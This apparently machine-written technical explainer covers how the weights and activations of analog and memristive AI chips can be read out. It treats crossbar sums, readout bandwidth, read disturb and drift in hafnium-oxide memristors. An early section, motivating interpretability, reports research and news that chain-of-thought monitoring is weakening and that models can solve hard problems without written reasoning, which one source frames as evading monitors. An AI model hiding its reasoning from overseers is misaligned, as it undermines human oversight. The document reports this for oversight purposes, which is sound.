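# Reading the internal state of analog and memristive AI hardware: how reading disturbs it and how bandwidth limits it

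## What analog AI hardware stores and what it takes to read it

Analog AI hardware runs neural networks using physical quantities, such as currents and voltages, instead of binary numbers. Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, which are numbers fixed by training, then adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer. The intermediate values, which depend on the input, are called activations. On a digital chip, weights and activations are binary numbers that a program can copy out. On an analog chip, a weight may be the conductance of a tiny device, meaning how easily current flows through it, and an activation may be a voltage on a wire. Reading either one requires a measurement, which takes time and can change the value.

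Engineers build these chips mainly to save energy. Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying vectors by matrices, and a digital processor has to fetch each matrix of weights from memory again and again. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) calls this traffic a key source of energy inefficiency. The IBM chip it describes leaves the weights in place and does the multiplication inside the memory.

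### Why look inside at all

Interpretability, the study of how a network produces its output, starts from the network's weights and activations. For instance, a researcher might train an activation classifier, a small separate model that predicts from a network's activations whether the network is handling a harmful request. Training the classifier requires access to those activations.

Overseers of language models have also had an easier source, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) note in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that monitoring can use actions or activations but has so far also relied on this text. Their experiments indicate that the text will become a poorer guide as models grow more capable. OpenAI is looking into activation monitoring as one alternative, according to Financial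 Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also reports, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Some are weakening faster than its researchers anticipated, according to the technical paper behind the report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). One of AISI's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

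Frontier models of this kind run on digital processors, so their developers can at least copy the activations exactly. An audit of a neuromorphic chip, whose circuits imitate the brain's neurons, would have to meet the same demand with much poorer access.

### Bits and conductances

A digital memory cell stores one bit as a high or low voltage or charge. The read circuit only has to detect whether the voltage is above or below a threshold. If 1 volt means "1" and 0 volts means "0", a cell that has sagged to 0.9 volts still reads as 1, and the copy is written at a full volt. Because each copy removes small errors, the thousandth copy is the same as the first. Eight such cells can store a weight with 256 possible values.

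An analog computer represents a value directly by the size of a physical quantity (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026, *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*). Analog AI hardware usually stores a network's weights in memristors, two-terminal devices whose conductance depends on the voltages applied to them earlier and persists afterwards. Memristors include resistive memory (RRAM) and phase-change memory (PCM). In oxide RRAM, voltage moves charged defects through a thin layer. In PCM, pulses of heat switch part of a small volume of material between a crystalline form that conducts well and a glassy form that conducts badly.

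To load a network, engineers assign the highest usable conductance to the largest weight and scale the rest in proportion, $G = W \cdot G_{\max}/W_{\max}$. Because conductance cannot be negative, positive and negative weights need separate devices. The IBM chip uses four PCM devices for each weight, two for each sign.

An analog value has no threshold for separating small errors from correct values. If a device's conductance should be 5.0 microsiemens (µS; a conductance of one siemens passes one ampere per volt) but has fallen to 4.9, nothing in the device shows that 4.9 is wrong. Copying the value requires measuring it and then programming a second device, and both steps add some error. In *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026) programmed their PCM devices by repeatedly applying pulses and checking the readings until each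 device was within 2% of its target.

Even when the trained weights exist in a file, someone may need to read the chip, because the file describes only what the chip was meant to hold. Two chips loaded from one file hold slightly different networks, and both keep changing with age. Where the devices themselves do the learning, there may be no file. In *Temporal correlation detection using computational phase-change memory* (2017), Sebastian, Tuma and colleagues assigned each of a million streams of binary events to its own PCM device. When a stream showed an event, its device could receive a pulse, which was stronger when many streams were active at that moment. Devices whose streams tended to be active together gradually reached a high conductance. The result existed only as that pattern of conductances, so the researchers had to read the array to get it.

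### Four devices, two sums

A crossbar is a grid of wires with a memory device at each crossing. Digital-to-analog converters put the inputs on the rows as voltages, and each column wire collects current. Two laws of physics then do the arithmetic. By Ohm's law, the current through a device is its conductance times the voltage across it. By Kirchhoff's current law, currents that flow into the same wire add up. Column $j$ therefore carries

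$$I_j = \sum_i G_{ij} V_i,$$

which is one entry of a matrix-vector multiplication (MVM).

A two-by-two crossbar illustrates what this means for an observer. The conductances below are within the 0.1 to 10 µS range that *ClipFormer* (Bhattacharjee, Moitra and Panda, 2024) uses to simulate RRAM crossbars.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.2 V | 2 µS | 8 µS |
| Row 2, at 0.1 V | 5 µS | 1 µS |

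Microsiemens times volts give microamperes (µA). Column 1 carries 2 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 µA. Column 2 carries 8 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.6 + 0.1 = 1.7 µA. The design is attractive because both sums appear at the same moment, as they would with hundreds of columns.

An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) at the end of each column turns the total current into a number, which is 0.9 for column 1. The 0.4 and the 0.5 were added together on the wire, and no circuit measured them separately. Two devices of 3 µS each would have given the same total (0.6 + 0.3), and so would devices of 4 and 1 µS (0.8 + 0.1). The network doesn't need the separate values, because its next layer uses only the sum. But an observer can't work out how much each weight contributed from the total alone, because it gives one equation with two unknowns.

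An observer can measure each device separately by applying a voltage to one row at a time. With 0.2 V on row 1 and row 2 disconnected, column 1 carries 0.4 µA, so its upper device has a conductance of 2 µS. With 0.2 V on row 2 and row 1 disconnected, the column carries 1.0 µA, so its lower device has a conductance of 5 µS. The observer can then calculate the two products for any input, though this reconstruction is only as accurate as the measured conductances.

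Estimating the weights in a column of 256 devices requires at least 256 independent input patterns, and using more reduces the error from noise. Le Gallo and colleagues sent 2,048 random input vectors through each 256 × 256 array of the IBM chip and then computed the weight matrix that best fitted the outputs. They did this to characterise the chip's errors, but an auditor could use the same method to estimate the weights, provided the chip can be taken out of normal use for that long.

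### From the cell to the computer outside

The prototype Sebastian and colleagues used is old, but it shows the whole path a single value takes. Suppose the 2 µS device is in the prototype's array.

Address circuits first select the cell by activating the two wires that cross at it, a word line and a bit line. A transistor in the cell acts as the switch. The chip then applies its read voltage, 0.2 V, to the bit line, and the device passes 0.4 µA. In arrays whose cells lack transistors, current leaks through neighbouring cells along "sneak paths" and corrupts the reading, as *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) describes.

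That current charges a capacitor for a fixed time, raising its voltage by $V = It/C$. With illustrative values of 1 picofarad for the capacitance and half a microsecond for the charging time, the voltage reaches 0.2 V. This integration smooths out fast noise, but a small current needs time to build up a voltage that the next circuit can distinguish.

Large currents cause the opposite problem. *A Time-Based Readout for Vector-Matrix Multiplication in Fully Analog Memristive SNNs* (2026) puts the column currents of large arrays in the microampere to milliampere range. A capacitor charged by one milliampere for the same half microsecond would need a capacitance of 500 picofarads to reach only 1 V, and a capacitor that large takes up a lot of chip area. The alternative is extra circuitry to scale the current down.

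The ADC then assigns the capacitor's voltage to one of 256 steps and outputs an 8-bit number. The full read takes 1 microsecond on the 2017 chip. The chip then sends the number to two boards of programmable logic connected to a host computer.

Applying the voltage, integrating and converting can all run in parallel if every summing wire has its own converter. The IBM chip has 256 converters per array, so it can convert 256 of an array's sums at once. The results then pass one after another along a 24-bit bus that the converters share. The links from each array to its neighbours have eight channels, each moving one bit per clock cycle.

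In many designs, signals have to wait even earlier, because high-resolution converters are slow and several columns often share one. Reading devices individually adds another wait, because devices on the same summing wire must be read one at a time to keep their currents from merging.

The time for a complete readout follows from three numbers:

$$\text{readout time} = \frac{\text{number of values} \times \text{bits per value}}{\text{bandwidth}}$$

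The slowest stage sets the bandwidth, in bits per second. The 2017 array has 512 × 2,048 = 1,048,576 cells. At one 8-bit read per microsecond, or 8 million bits per second, reading every cell once takes about 1.05 seconds. Reading a billion weights at the same rate would take 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes.

An observer has some choice over both terms in the numerator, the number of values and the bits per value. Syed and colleagues measured a little over 5 bits of effective precision for complete MVMs on their array, and they give 3 to 4 bits as typical of other such memories. Sending 12 bits per value from hardware like that lengthens the readout and adds little information. Reading each device several times to average out noise multiplies the number of values.

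A slow readout matters more for activations than for weights. A weight changes little in a second, but an activation lasts only until the next input replaces it, which may be microseconds later. If the readout takes longer than that, the activations not yet read are lost, unless the chip can buffer them or pause.

### What reading changes, and what changes anyway

In hardware, a probe is anything used to access an internal signal, such as a read pulse, a converter on a wire or a contact pad. Probe disturbance is any change the probe causes in the system being observed.

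The most lasting kind of disturbance is a change in conductance, called read disturb. Voltage programs a memristor, and reading it also applies a voltage, though a smaller one. *Reliability aspects of binary vector-matrix-multiplications using ReRAM devices* (Bengel et al., 2022) describes the mechanism for oxide devices, whose conductance depends on how many oxygen vacancies (positively charged gaps in the oxide) lie close to one electrode. A read voltage pushes the vacancies slightly towards that electrode or away from it, depending on its polarity, so reads tend to raise the conductance in one direction and lower it in the other. The shifts accumulate and can eventually flip a cell to the opposite state, although the paper reports only minor effects within ten seconds at typical read voltages.

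Electrical loading works differently, because any circuit attached to an analog node draws some current from it or adds capacitance to it. For example, if a node receives 0.5 V through a 100-kilohm resistance, attaching a 1-megohm meter lowers the node to about 0.45 V for as long as the meter stays on, because the two resistances divide the voltage. If that voltage is the input to a neuron, the network computes with a value 9% too low.

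Converters differ considerably in how much they let the column wire's voltage vary. In the design that Bengel and colleagues simulated, the column wire itself powers a small oscillator, and a counter counts the pulses. The wire's voltage, and therefore the voltage across every device on it, changes with the column current. The converters on the IBM chip hold the wire at a fixed voltage during the measurement. Loading is a probe disturbance when it comes from a circuit added for observation, since a permanently attached converter is part of the chip's normal behaviour.

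Reading the state can also alter timing. Ulmann and colleagues describe a HALT mode in general-purpose analog computers that stops the integrators, the elements that accumulate a signal over time, so that a user can read their values. If all the integrators stop together and hold their voltages perfectly, the computation can resume unaffected. But real capacitors leak a little during the halt, and if the chip is steering a robot, the robot's surroundings keep changing.

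Analog hardware can be read without halting the computation only if the read is fast by comparison. According to Ulmann and colleagues, recent single-chip analog computers run at more than a million times the speed of a reference integrator that works in real time. On such a machine, a one-microsecond read blurs together more than a second of the simulated process.

Drift and read noise occur whether or not anyone reads the device. Drift in PCM is a gradual fall in the conductance of the glassy material after programming, and read noise is a random fluctuation around the resting value. Engineers usually model drift as $G(t) = G(t_0)\,(t/t_0)^{-\nu}$, where a larger $\nu$ means a less stable device. Syed and colleagues found a low median $\nu$ of 0.006 in one variant of their device. At that value, the conductance still falls by 8% between one second and twelve days after programming, a factor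 of about a million in time.

Read noise is fairly easy to tell from read disturb, because noise doesn't change the average conductance, while read disturb shifts it in a direction that depends on the polarity of the read voltage. Averaging repeated readings reduces the noise only to a limited extent, because much of it is slow fluctuation. Drift is harder to separate from read disturb because it also shifts the average. An experimenter can separate the two cleanly by programming two groups of devices at the same time, reading one group repeatedly and the other only at the beginning and end, and comparing the changes in conductance. Without the second group, a change after a million reads could be read disturb, drift or both.

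### Memory that reading erases

Reading a ferroelectric memory cell of the standard design erases the bit it stores. Each cell contains a capacitor with a material that stays polarised in one of two directions after the electric field is removed, and the two directions represent 1 and 0. To read the cell, the circuit forces it to 0 and measures the current. If the cell held a 1, the polarisation flips and the moving charge produces a brief pulse, but if it already held a 0, almost no current flows. Either way, the cell now holds a 0, so the memory has to write the original bit back.

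Every read therefore wears the cell, as a write does. Ferroelectric cells survive roughly 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. At a million reads per second, a cell at the lower end of that range would wear out in under three hours and one at the upper end in about 32 years.

Users of this memory need not notice the erasure, because a bit can be restored exactly. Each restoration of an analog weight would instead add measurement and programming error, and the next read would start from the altered value. If every rewrite landed at random within 2% of its target, the margin that Syed and colleagues worked to, the weight would typically be about 12% away from its original value after a hundred reads, even with perfect measurements.

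## How repeated reading changes a hafnium-oxide memristor

A hafnium-oxide memristor keeps its value when read, so the chip doesn't have to write the value back. But read disturb accumulates, and over millions of reads it can change the stored weight.

The device is a few nanometres of hafnium oxide between two metal electrodes. Before first use, engineers apply a large voltage that forms a chain of oxygen vacancies through the oxide. This chain, called the filament, then carries nearly all the current. A voltage in one direction (set) builds up the filament and raises the conductance, while a voltage in the opposite direction (reset) breaks it near one electrode and lowers the conductance.

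The voltages that program a device are only a few times higher than those that read it. In *Local learning with imperfect analog synapses* (2026), the researchers read their hafnium-oxide array at 0.2 V and lower its conductances with 0.9 V reset pulses. A single 1.0 V pulse lowered the conductance of a fifth of the devices by more than 25 µS, while a 0.8 V pulse lowered none by that much. *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability* (2026) describes an array that learns entirely through reset pulses below 1 V.

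### Half a second of stress

*Impact of Read Disturb on Multilevel RRAM based Inference Engine*, by Shim, Luo and colleagues, reports measurements from 2020 that later work still builds on. They tested a 64-kilobit chip from the Taiwanese manufacturer Winbond, with 256 × 256 memristors and a transistor in each cell. They programmed the cells to four states, enough for a 2-bit weight. The filament is broken in the high-resistance state and whole in the other three, whose conductances (low, middle and high) are evenly spaced.

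The researchers then applied between 0.3 and 0.7 V to the cells in pulses totaling up to 500 ms. Between pulses they measured the resistance at only 50 mV, so that the measurement would add little stress. They tested about 200 cells at each voltage for the high-resistance state, but the curves for the low-conductance state, one of the most fragile, are averages over only 18 cells.

They converted the stress time to a number of reads by assuming that each read lasts 10 nanoseconds, which makes half a second equal to 5 × 10<sup>7</sup> reads. This conversion is valid only if the total time under voltage is all that matters, and the result depends heavily on the assumed read length. The array in *Local learning with imperfect analog synapses* takes 5 microseconds per read, so one of its reads is equivalent to 500 of the 10-nanosecond reads.

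### A gap that closes and a filament that widens

In the high-resistance state, a gap separates the end of the filament from the electrode, and electrons have to tunnel across it. The resistance rises exponentially with the gap's width $g$: in the fitted model, each extra 0.3 nanometres multiplies it by 2.7. A read voltage in the set direction pulls vacancies into the gap. Shim, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Investigation of Read Disturb and Bipolar Read Scheme*, an extended account of the same experiment, model the speed at which the gap closes as

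$$\frac{dg}{dt} = -v_0\, e^{-E_a/kT} \sinh\!\left(\frac{\gamma a_0}{L}\cdot\frac{qV}{kT}\right), \qquad \gamma = \gamma_0 - \beta\left(\frac{g}{g_0}\right)^3.$$

Here $E_a$ is the energy barrier a vacancy must cross to hop to the next site, $a_0$ is the length of a hop, $L$ is the length of the filament, $q$ is the electron's charge and $kT$ is the thermal energy. The hyperbolic sine makes the speed almost exponential in the read voltage $V$. The factor $\gamma$ measures how strongly the electric field concentrates at the gap. It grows as the gap narrows, so the gap closes faster and faster. As a result, the resistance changes little for a while and then drops sharply, sometimes by several orders of magnitude.

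The same factor makes the gap's starting width very important. With the fitted parameters, $\gamma$ is 24 in a cell with a 0.6-nanometre gap and 17 in a cell with a 1.2-nanometre gap. At 0.7 V, the second cell has about seven times the resistance of the first, and its gap begins to close some 2,700 times more slowly. The measurements show a spread of this kind. About 10% of the cells, those with the lowest initial resistance, had already changed after 500 milliseconds at 0.4 V, while the 10% with the highest initial resistance had not changed after the same time at 0.7 V.

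In the three conducting states, which have no gap to close, reading widens the filament. The model treats the filament as a cone whose conductance is proportional to its top radius. The fitted radii are 6.4 nanometres for the low state, 12.0 for the middle one and 17.8 for the high one. Reading makes all three grow towards the same limit of 19.0 nanometres, which Shim and colleagues attribute to the size of the cell. Reading can therefore almost triple the conductance of a cell in the low state and raise the middle state by 58%, but can raise the high state by only 7%. A cell that has reached the limit retains no trace of which of the three weights it started with.

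The widening sets in gradually, after a characteristic time that depends steeply on voltage:

$$t_{ch} = 6500 \cdot e^{-38V + 0.7} \text{ seconds.}$$

At 0.3 V the exponent is −11.4 + 0.7 = −10.7, which gives 0.147 seconds, or about 15 million reads of 10 nanoseconds. This lies inside the half-second that the test covered. The formula gives the following values at other voltages:

| Read voltage | Growth sets in after | Number of 10 ns reads |
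|---|---|---|
| 0.7 V | 37 ns | 4 |
| 0.6 V | 1.6 µs | 160 |
| 0.5 V | 73 µs | 7,300 |
| 0.4 V | 3.3 ms | 330,000 |
| 0.3 V | 0.15 s | 15 million |
| 0.2 V (extrapolated) | 6.6 s | 660 million |

Each reduction of 0.1 V multiplies the time by 45. The last row lies below the tested range, and the formula certainly fails at some lower voltage, because it gives 3.6 hours at zero volts, where read disturb can't occur.

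A second fitted formula, $t_{sat} = 10^{-14.7V+6.7}$ seconds, gives the time at which the widening levels off. This is about a quarter of a millisecond at 0.7 V but 6.6 seconds at 0.4 V, more than ten times the length of the test. The common end point was therefore measured only at the higher voltages and is predicted at the lower ones. Paul, Song and colleagues (2022), in *On the Mitigation of Read Disturbances in Neuromorphic Inference Hardware*, use this formula for the time a conducting cell takes to change state and calculate from it how often a chip must reprogram its weights. The resulting interval seems too long, because at 0.4 V the widening starts about 2,000 times earlier than it levels off, so a chip on that schedule would have drifted weights most of the time.

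*Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks*, a theoretical design, goes further and treats the number of reads as effectively unlimited. Its argument also rests on a hyperbolic sine, $\sinh(V/V_0)$, which is supposed to make the effect of reading negligible next to that of writing. But $V_0$ in this design is about 1 V, so a 2 V programming pulse moves the filament only 18 times as fast as a 0.2 V read. The slope measured on the Winbond chip corresponds to a $V_0$ of 26 mV, a much steeper dependence on voltage, and the effect of reading at 0.3 V still becomes detectable after a fraction of a second.

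### How small drifts add up in a column

Ordinary data storage would tolerate much of this drift. A two-bit cell has four conductance ranges, one for each value, and it reads correctly as long as its conductance stays within the intended range. If the conductance drifts into another range, an error-correcting code can usually correct the error. The memory stores a few extra check bits with each block of data and uses any mismatch between the two to find the wrong bit.

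An error-correcting code can't check the individual memristors in a crossbar column, because the chip digitizes only their summed current. Every small drift in a memristor changes that sum. Shim and colleagues conclude that memristors need to be much more reliable when used as weights than when used for data storage.

The error in a column's current depends on the direction of the drifts as well as their size. Suppose a column has 256 devices of 10 µS, each with 0.3 V across it. Each device passes 3 µA, so the column carries 768 µA. If every conductance is wrong by 1% in a random direction, the errors largely cancel, and the total is typically off by 0.01 × 3 × √256 = 0.48 µA. Read disturb in the set direction raises every conductance. If each rises by 1%, the total rises by 7.7 µA, which is more than the current through two devices.

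Designs that represent a weight as the difference between two devices remove part of the error, because any increase the two devices share cancels when the circuit subtracts their currents. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses* relies on this cancellation. Error remains when the devices drift unequally. If one device is in the high state and the other in the low state, the first can gain 7% and the second can nearly triple, which shrinks the weight towards zero.

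Shim and colleagues simulated how drift would affect a neural network's accuracy. They tested VGG-8, an eight-layer image classifier with 2-bit weights, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Each simulated cell held one weight, which changed by the ratio the drift model predicted. Without drift, the network classified 91.72% of the images correctly. At a read voltage of 0.3 V, it kept that accuracy for 2 × 10<sup>7</sup> reads. At 0.7 V, according to the extended account, accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing, within 20 reads. The figures in that account also imply that at 0.4 V accuracy stays above 80% for about 540,000 reads.

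These limits are close to the onset times in the table, so the network tolerates little drift once the filaments begin to widen. This agreement doesn't confirm the drift model, because the simulation uses it. Most of the loss came from the low and middle states, as expected, since their filaments have more room to grow.

The first layers of VGG-8 apply the same small set of weights at each of the 1,024 positions in a 32 × 32 image, so classifying one image takes at least 1,024 reads of those weights. At one read per position, 2 × 10<sup>7</sup> reads are enough for only about 20,000 images, or two passes through the CIFAR-10 test set. The actual number of images would be somewhat higher, because an input of zero puts no voltage on its row.

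Accuracy can also miss changes to the weights. Paul and colleagues shifted the resistances of weights in the fully connected layers of five image classifiers, all with three-level weights. On average, between a third and two-fifths of the weights could move by one level before accuracy fell by 1%. An auditor who copied the shifted weights from the chip would have a wrong copy of the trained network, even though its accuracy had barely changed.

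### Lower voltage, longer reads

Because disturbance rises so steeply with voltage, lowering the read voltage is the obvious way to reduce it. A lower voltage also produces a smaller current, which is harder to measure, and how much harder depends on the noise.

Thermal noise is unavoidable. The random motion of electrons makes the current through any conductor fluctuate, and when a circuit averages that current over a time $t$, the fluctuation has a variance of $2kTG/t$. The signal is $GV$. The relative error of a read is therefore

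$$\frac{\sigma_I}{I} = \frac{\sqrt{2kTG/t}}{GV} = \sqrt{\frac{2kT}{G V^2 t}}.$$

The device turns $GV^2t$ of energy into heat during the read, so halving the error takes four times the energy. In *Energy Scaling Advantages of Resistive Memory Crossbar Based Computation*, Agarwal, Quach and colleagues (2016) obtain a factor of 4 instead of 2 because they assume a measurement bandwidth of $1/t$ rather than the $1/(2t)$ of ideal averaging. The scaling with voltage and time is the same.

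If the read voltage is lowered from 0.3 to 0.2 V, each read must last (0.3/0.2)² = 2.25 times as long to keep the thermal error constant, for instance 22.5 nanoseconds instead of 10. If the formula still holds at 0.2 V, the onset time rises about 45-fold, from 0.15 to 6.6 seconds. The device then withstands about 20 times as many reads of the same precision, 290 million instead of 15 million. In general, the number of reads is proportional to $V^2 e^{-38V}$, which rises as the voltage falls until about 0.05 V, far outside the range where the fit is reliable.

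At typical conductances, thermal noise hardly limits a read. *Neuromorphic on-chip recognition of saliva samples of COPD and healthy controls* gives nominal currents at 0.2 V for a hafnium-oxide array of 30 µA in the conducting state and 5 µA in the high-resistance state, which correspond to 150 and 25 µS. An 8-bit measurement divides the range into 256 steps. To keep thermal noise to half a step at 150 µS, a read needs only 0.36 nanoseconds. With a much stricter margin of six standard deviations between neighbouring levels, it needs about 3 nanoseconds. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses* uses the same stricter margin and gives about 930 distinguishable levels, nearly 10 bits, for a 10-nanosecond read.

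Reads take microseconds partly because of slower and larger kinds of noise. Defects near the filament capture and release electrons, making the current jump between two or more values, which is called random telegraph noise. According to *Compact and Energy-Efficient Memristive Spiking Neuromorphic Accelerator for Bio-inspired Interception Tasks* (2026), these jumps are larger relative to the current in low-conductance hafnium-oxide devices. *Benchmarking stochasticity behind reproducibility* (2024), a study of tantalum-oxide memristors, notes that low-frequency noise often exceeds the thermal floor. This noise comes from fluctuations in the conductance, so the error in the current shrinks in proportion to the read voltage. Lowering the read voltage to 0.2 V therefore doesn't increase the relative error, and reading for longer does little to reduce it.

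Converter noise, by contrast, doesn't shrink with the signal. Lowering the voltage by a third lowers the current by a third, so the measuring capacitor must charge for 1.5 times as long to reach the same voltage. If the amplifier adds rapid random noise, the factor is again 2.25. Either increase is small compared with the 45-fold gain in onset time. Shim and colleagues say the main obstacle to reading below 0.3 V is building a converter that can work with the smaller currents at all.

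A converter precise enough for the network may be far too coarse for an observer trying to read the state of its devices. *Two-step write-verify scheme and impact of the read noise* (2020) reports that cells in intermediate states are vulnerable to read noise at 0.2 V, but that the combined noise of a column doesn't disturb the 5-bit converter required for a 128 × 128 array with 2-bit cells. Such a converter has 32 steps, each about 3% of its range, so a 1% drift in every device could leave its output unchanged. According to *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses*, preserving all the information in a column's sum requires as many bits as a single cell holds plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells. That is 9 bits for the 128-row array, and 16 for a column of 256 cells with 8 bits each.

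Telegraph noise can be part of the state an observer wants to read. *The Weight Is in the Reading* (2026) points out that two hafnium-oxide devices with the same average conductance may differ in incomplete channels beside the main filament. A single read returns only the average, so detecting this difference requires the statistics of many reads and therefore more time under voltage. Ten thousand reads of 5 microseconds add up to 50 milliseconds. At 0.3 V that is a third of the onset time for widening, while at 0.2 V it would be less than 1%, again by extrapolation.

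### Why other chips give different answers

Two experiments from 2024 seem to contradict the Winbond results, and they do so in opposite directions.

Pelke, Staudigl and colleagues (2024), in *A Fully Automated Platform for Evaluating ReRAM Crossbars*, tested a 12 × 7 array of hafnium-oxide cells at ten read voltages between −0.3 and +0.3 V. At each voltage they set a cell, read it 100 times, reset it and read it another 100 times, and repeated this sequence 50 times. Some cells remained stable. Unstable cells switched from the high-resistance state to the conducting state after fewer than ten reads. Under positive voltages, the two states of an unstable cell overlapped significantly after ten reads. These voltages were no higher than the 0.3 V at which the simulated network on the Winbond cells lasted for 20 million reads.

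In *Implementation of binarized neural networks immune to device variation and voltage drop*, Ezzadeen, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) found cells that were much more stable than those on the Winbond chip, where half a second at 0.4 V changed a tenth of the high-resistance cells. They applied up to 10<sup>8</sup> pulses of 100 nanoseconds to hafnium-oxide devices in the high-resistance state, a total of 10 seconds under voltage. At 0.4 V and below, the mean resistance showed no trend, though the values became more spread out. At 0.6 V, the resistance fell to 70% of its original value after more than 10<sup>5</sup> pulses.

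The cells' starting state probably explains much of the difference between the two results. Ezzadeen and colleagues reset their cells with 2.5 V for 10 microseconds and no current limit, which should leave a wide gap in the filament, and wide gaps close slowly. Shim and colleagues programmed their cells without checking the result, so their high-resistance group included cells with narrow gaps. The two papers also reported different measures. A mean can stay constant while a few cells change a lot, and the growing spread in Ezzadeen's data suggests that some cells did change.

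Pelke's unstable cells were probably in worse condition at the start. Programming a cell gradually damages the oxide, and in this kind of device the damage mostly shifts the high-resistance state towards the conducting one. The test programmed every cell 1,000 times. Pelke and colleagues found that some cells endured only 100 measurements, while others still had a stable high-resistance state after 10,000 cycles. The reads were probably longer as well. If a laboratory instrument of this kind holds its voltage for a millisecond per read (an illustrative figure), ten reads apply voltage to the cell for as long as a million reads of 10 nanoseconds.

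Polarity explains another part of the difference. A positive read voltage on Pelke's array pushes cells in the set direction, towards the conducting state. With negative voltages, even the unstable cells had distinguishable states after 50 reads, although the high-resistance values varied widely. The stress on the Winbond chip also pushed towards higher conductance, so its results are for the less favourable direction. Jiang, Hsu and Wang (2022), in *Simulation of read-disturb-induced inference accuracy degradation in an RRAM-based neuromorphic circuit*, assume negative reads. The extended Winbond study tried alternating the two polarities, which is one of several remedies circuit designers have proposed.

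The read voltage varies across a crossbar because the wires have resistance, so cells far from the drivers receive less voltage than cells close by. In a simulated 128 × 128 crossbar, Paul and colleagues found 0.57 V across the most exposed cell and 0.4 V across the least exposed. By the Winbond formula, filaments in conducting cells would start to widen about 640 times sooner at 0.57 V than at 0.4 V. Reading the whole array with one nominal voltage therefore disturbs some cells far more than others.

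Pausing between reads also reduces the damage. When Ezzadeen and colleagues left a millisecond of rest after each pulse, the resistance at 0.6 V was still 86% of its original value after 10<sup>5</sup> pulses. Some of the displaced vacancies may drift back during the pause. The count of 5 × 10<sup>7</sup> reads is based on total time under voltage, which therefore overstates the damage from reads that are far apart. However, pauses make an inspection much slower. Reading 65,536 cells one at a time takes more than a minute with a millisecond of rest after each read, compared with a third of a second for 5-microsecond reads without pauses.

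For a healthy cell, a single read of 5 microseconds at 0.2 V uses less than a millionth of the extrapolated onset time, which is negligible compared with ordinary use. In a cell as worn as Pelke's unstable ones, a few reads could flip the weight. Unless the chip has recorded how often it programmed each cell, an inspector has to read the cells to find out which are worn.

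## A memristor array trained to withstand reading, and other remedies

How well a memristor's conductance survives reading depends partly on how it was programmed. The best evidence comes from the hafnium-oxide array trained entirely with reset pulses below 1 V. Reading every device in the trained network about 45,000 times barely changed its accuracy. When the same weights were written in the usual way, the same test reduced accuracy by nearly three percentage points.

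### Learning by lowering conductance

The usual way to program a memristor is write-and-verify, the cycle of pulses and check reads that Syed and colleagues used on their devices. The version the developers used for comparison applies set pulses and allows three attempts.

Their own method instead only lowers conductance during training. They first formed a thick filament in each device, strengthened it with three cycles of reset and set, and started training with every device at a high conductance. Training used single pulses of 0.9 V, each lasting 600 nanoseconds.

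A weight can still move both ways, because it is the difference between two devices:

$$W = s\,(G^+ - G^-),$$

where $s$ is a fixed scale factor. Suppose both devices start at 100 µS, so the weight is zero. Pulses that lower $G^-$ to 80 µS make the weight positive, and pulses on $G^+$ would make it negative. The size of each step is random, but its direction is fairly reliable. The training rule needs only the direction, since it ignores small corrections and applies one identical pulse for each of the others.

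The developers trained two-layer networks on up to 8,064 devices to tell four kinds of bear apart, using 32 numbers that a standard digital network had extracted from each photograph. Backpropagation, the standard training method, sends error signals backwards through the network, which requires extra circuits on a crossbar, so the developers also tried two methods that use only forward passes. In one, each layer learns to respond strongly to an image with the right label and weakly to the same image with a wrong label. In the other, each class has its own group of neurons in each layer, and the groups compete. These methods reached 89.5% and 89.6% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for backpropagation on the same hardware and about 93.8% in ordinary software.

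The chip stored the weights, but the multiplications were done on a computer using the measured conductances, so the computer had to read the whole array after every update. Training on 4,000 images in batches of 16, with 30 passes through the set, required about 7,500 complete readouts, which give an almost continuous record of the network's learning. A chip that calculated its own updates would not need these readouts, and its designers could save energy by leaving them out. At the laboratory's read length, reading the devices once per forward pass would use 21 millijoules over a training run, while the programming pulses used 0.25 millijoules.

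In the developers' explanation, the stability comes from thinning a thick filament gradually with gentle pulses. The resulting conductances last longer than those made by using a current limit to stop a filament's growth. Measurements on the Winbond chip fit this explanation. Shim and colleagues found that the low and middle states, which they made by limiting the set current, changed fastest under voltage of either polarity, and they attributed this to weak filaments. After 2,000 to 3,000 gentle pulses, however, the conductance starts to change much more irregularly, so the developers kept training to about 1,000 pulses per device or fewer.

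Part of the stability comes from the network's structure. A network trained by backpropagation lost three points of accuracy within a month, while one trained by competition lost none in two months. The developers credit the competitive network's larger final layer, which has 12 neurons per class instead of one. The extra neurons can't explain the advantage over write-and-verify, because both networks in that comparison had the same structure.

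### What 25 hours of reading can show

The developers took a network trained by competition and read all its devices every two seconds for 25 hours, recalculating its accuracy from the measured conductances every 200 seconds. The smoothed accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of its starting value, which is roughly three images in a test set of about 540. For comparison, they rounded the final weights of the same training run to six levels and wrote them to the array by write-and-verify. This version started at 90.07% and lost nearly three points, or about 16 images.

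Each read lasted 15 microseconds. A smaller array from the same group applies 0.2 V to its devices, in either direction, and the larger array probably uses a similar voltage. The larger array uses an estimated 20 to 40 picojoules per read, which is consistent with 0.2 V, since a 50 µS device at that voltage uses 30 picojoules in 15 microseconds.

The total time under voltage is then

$$45{,}000 \times 15\ \text{µs} = 0.675\ \text{s}.$$

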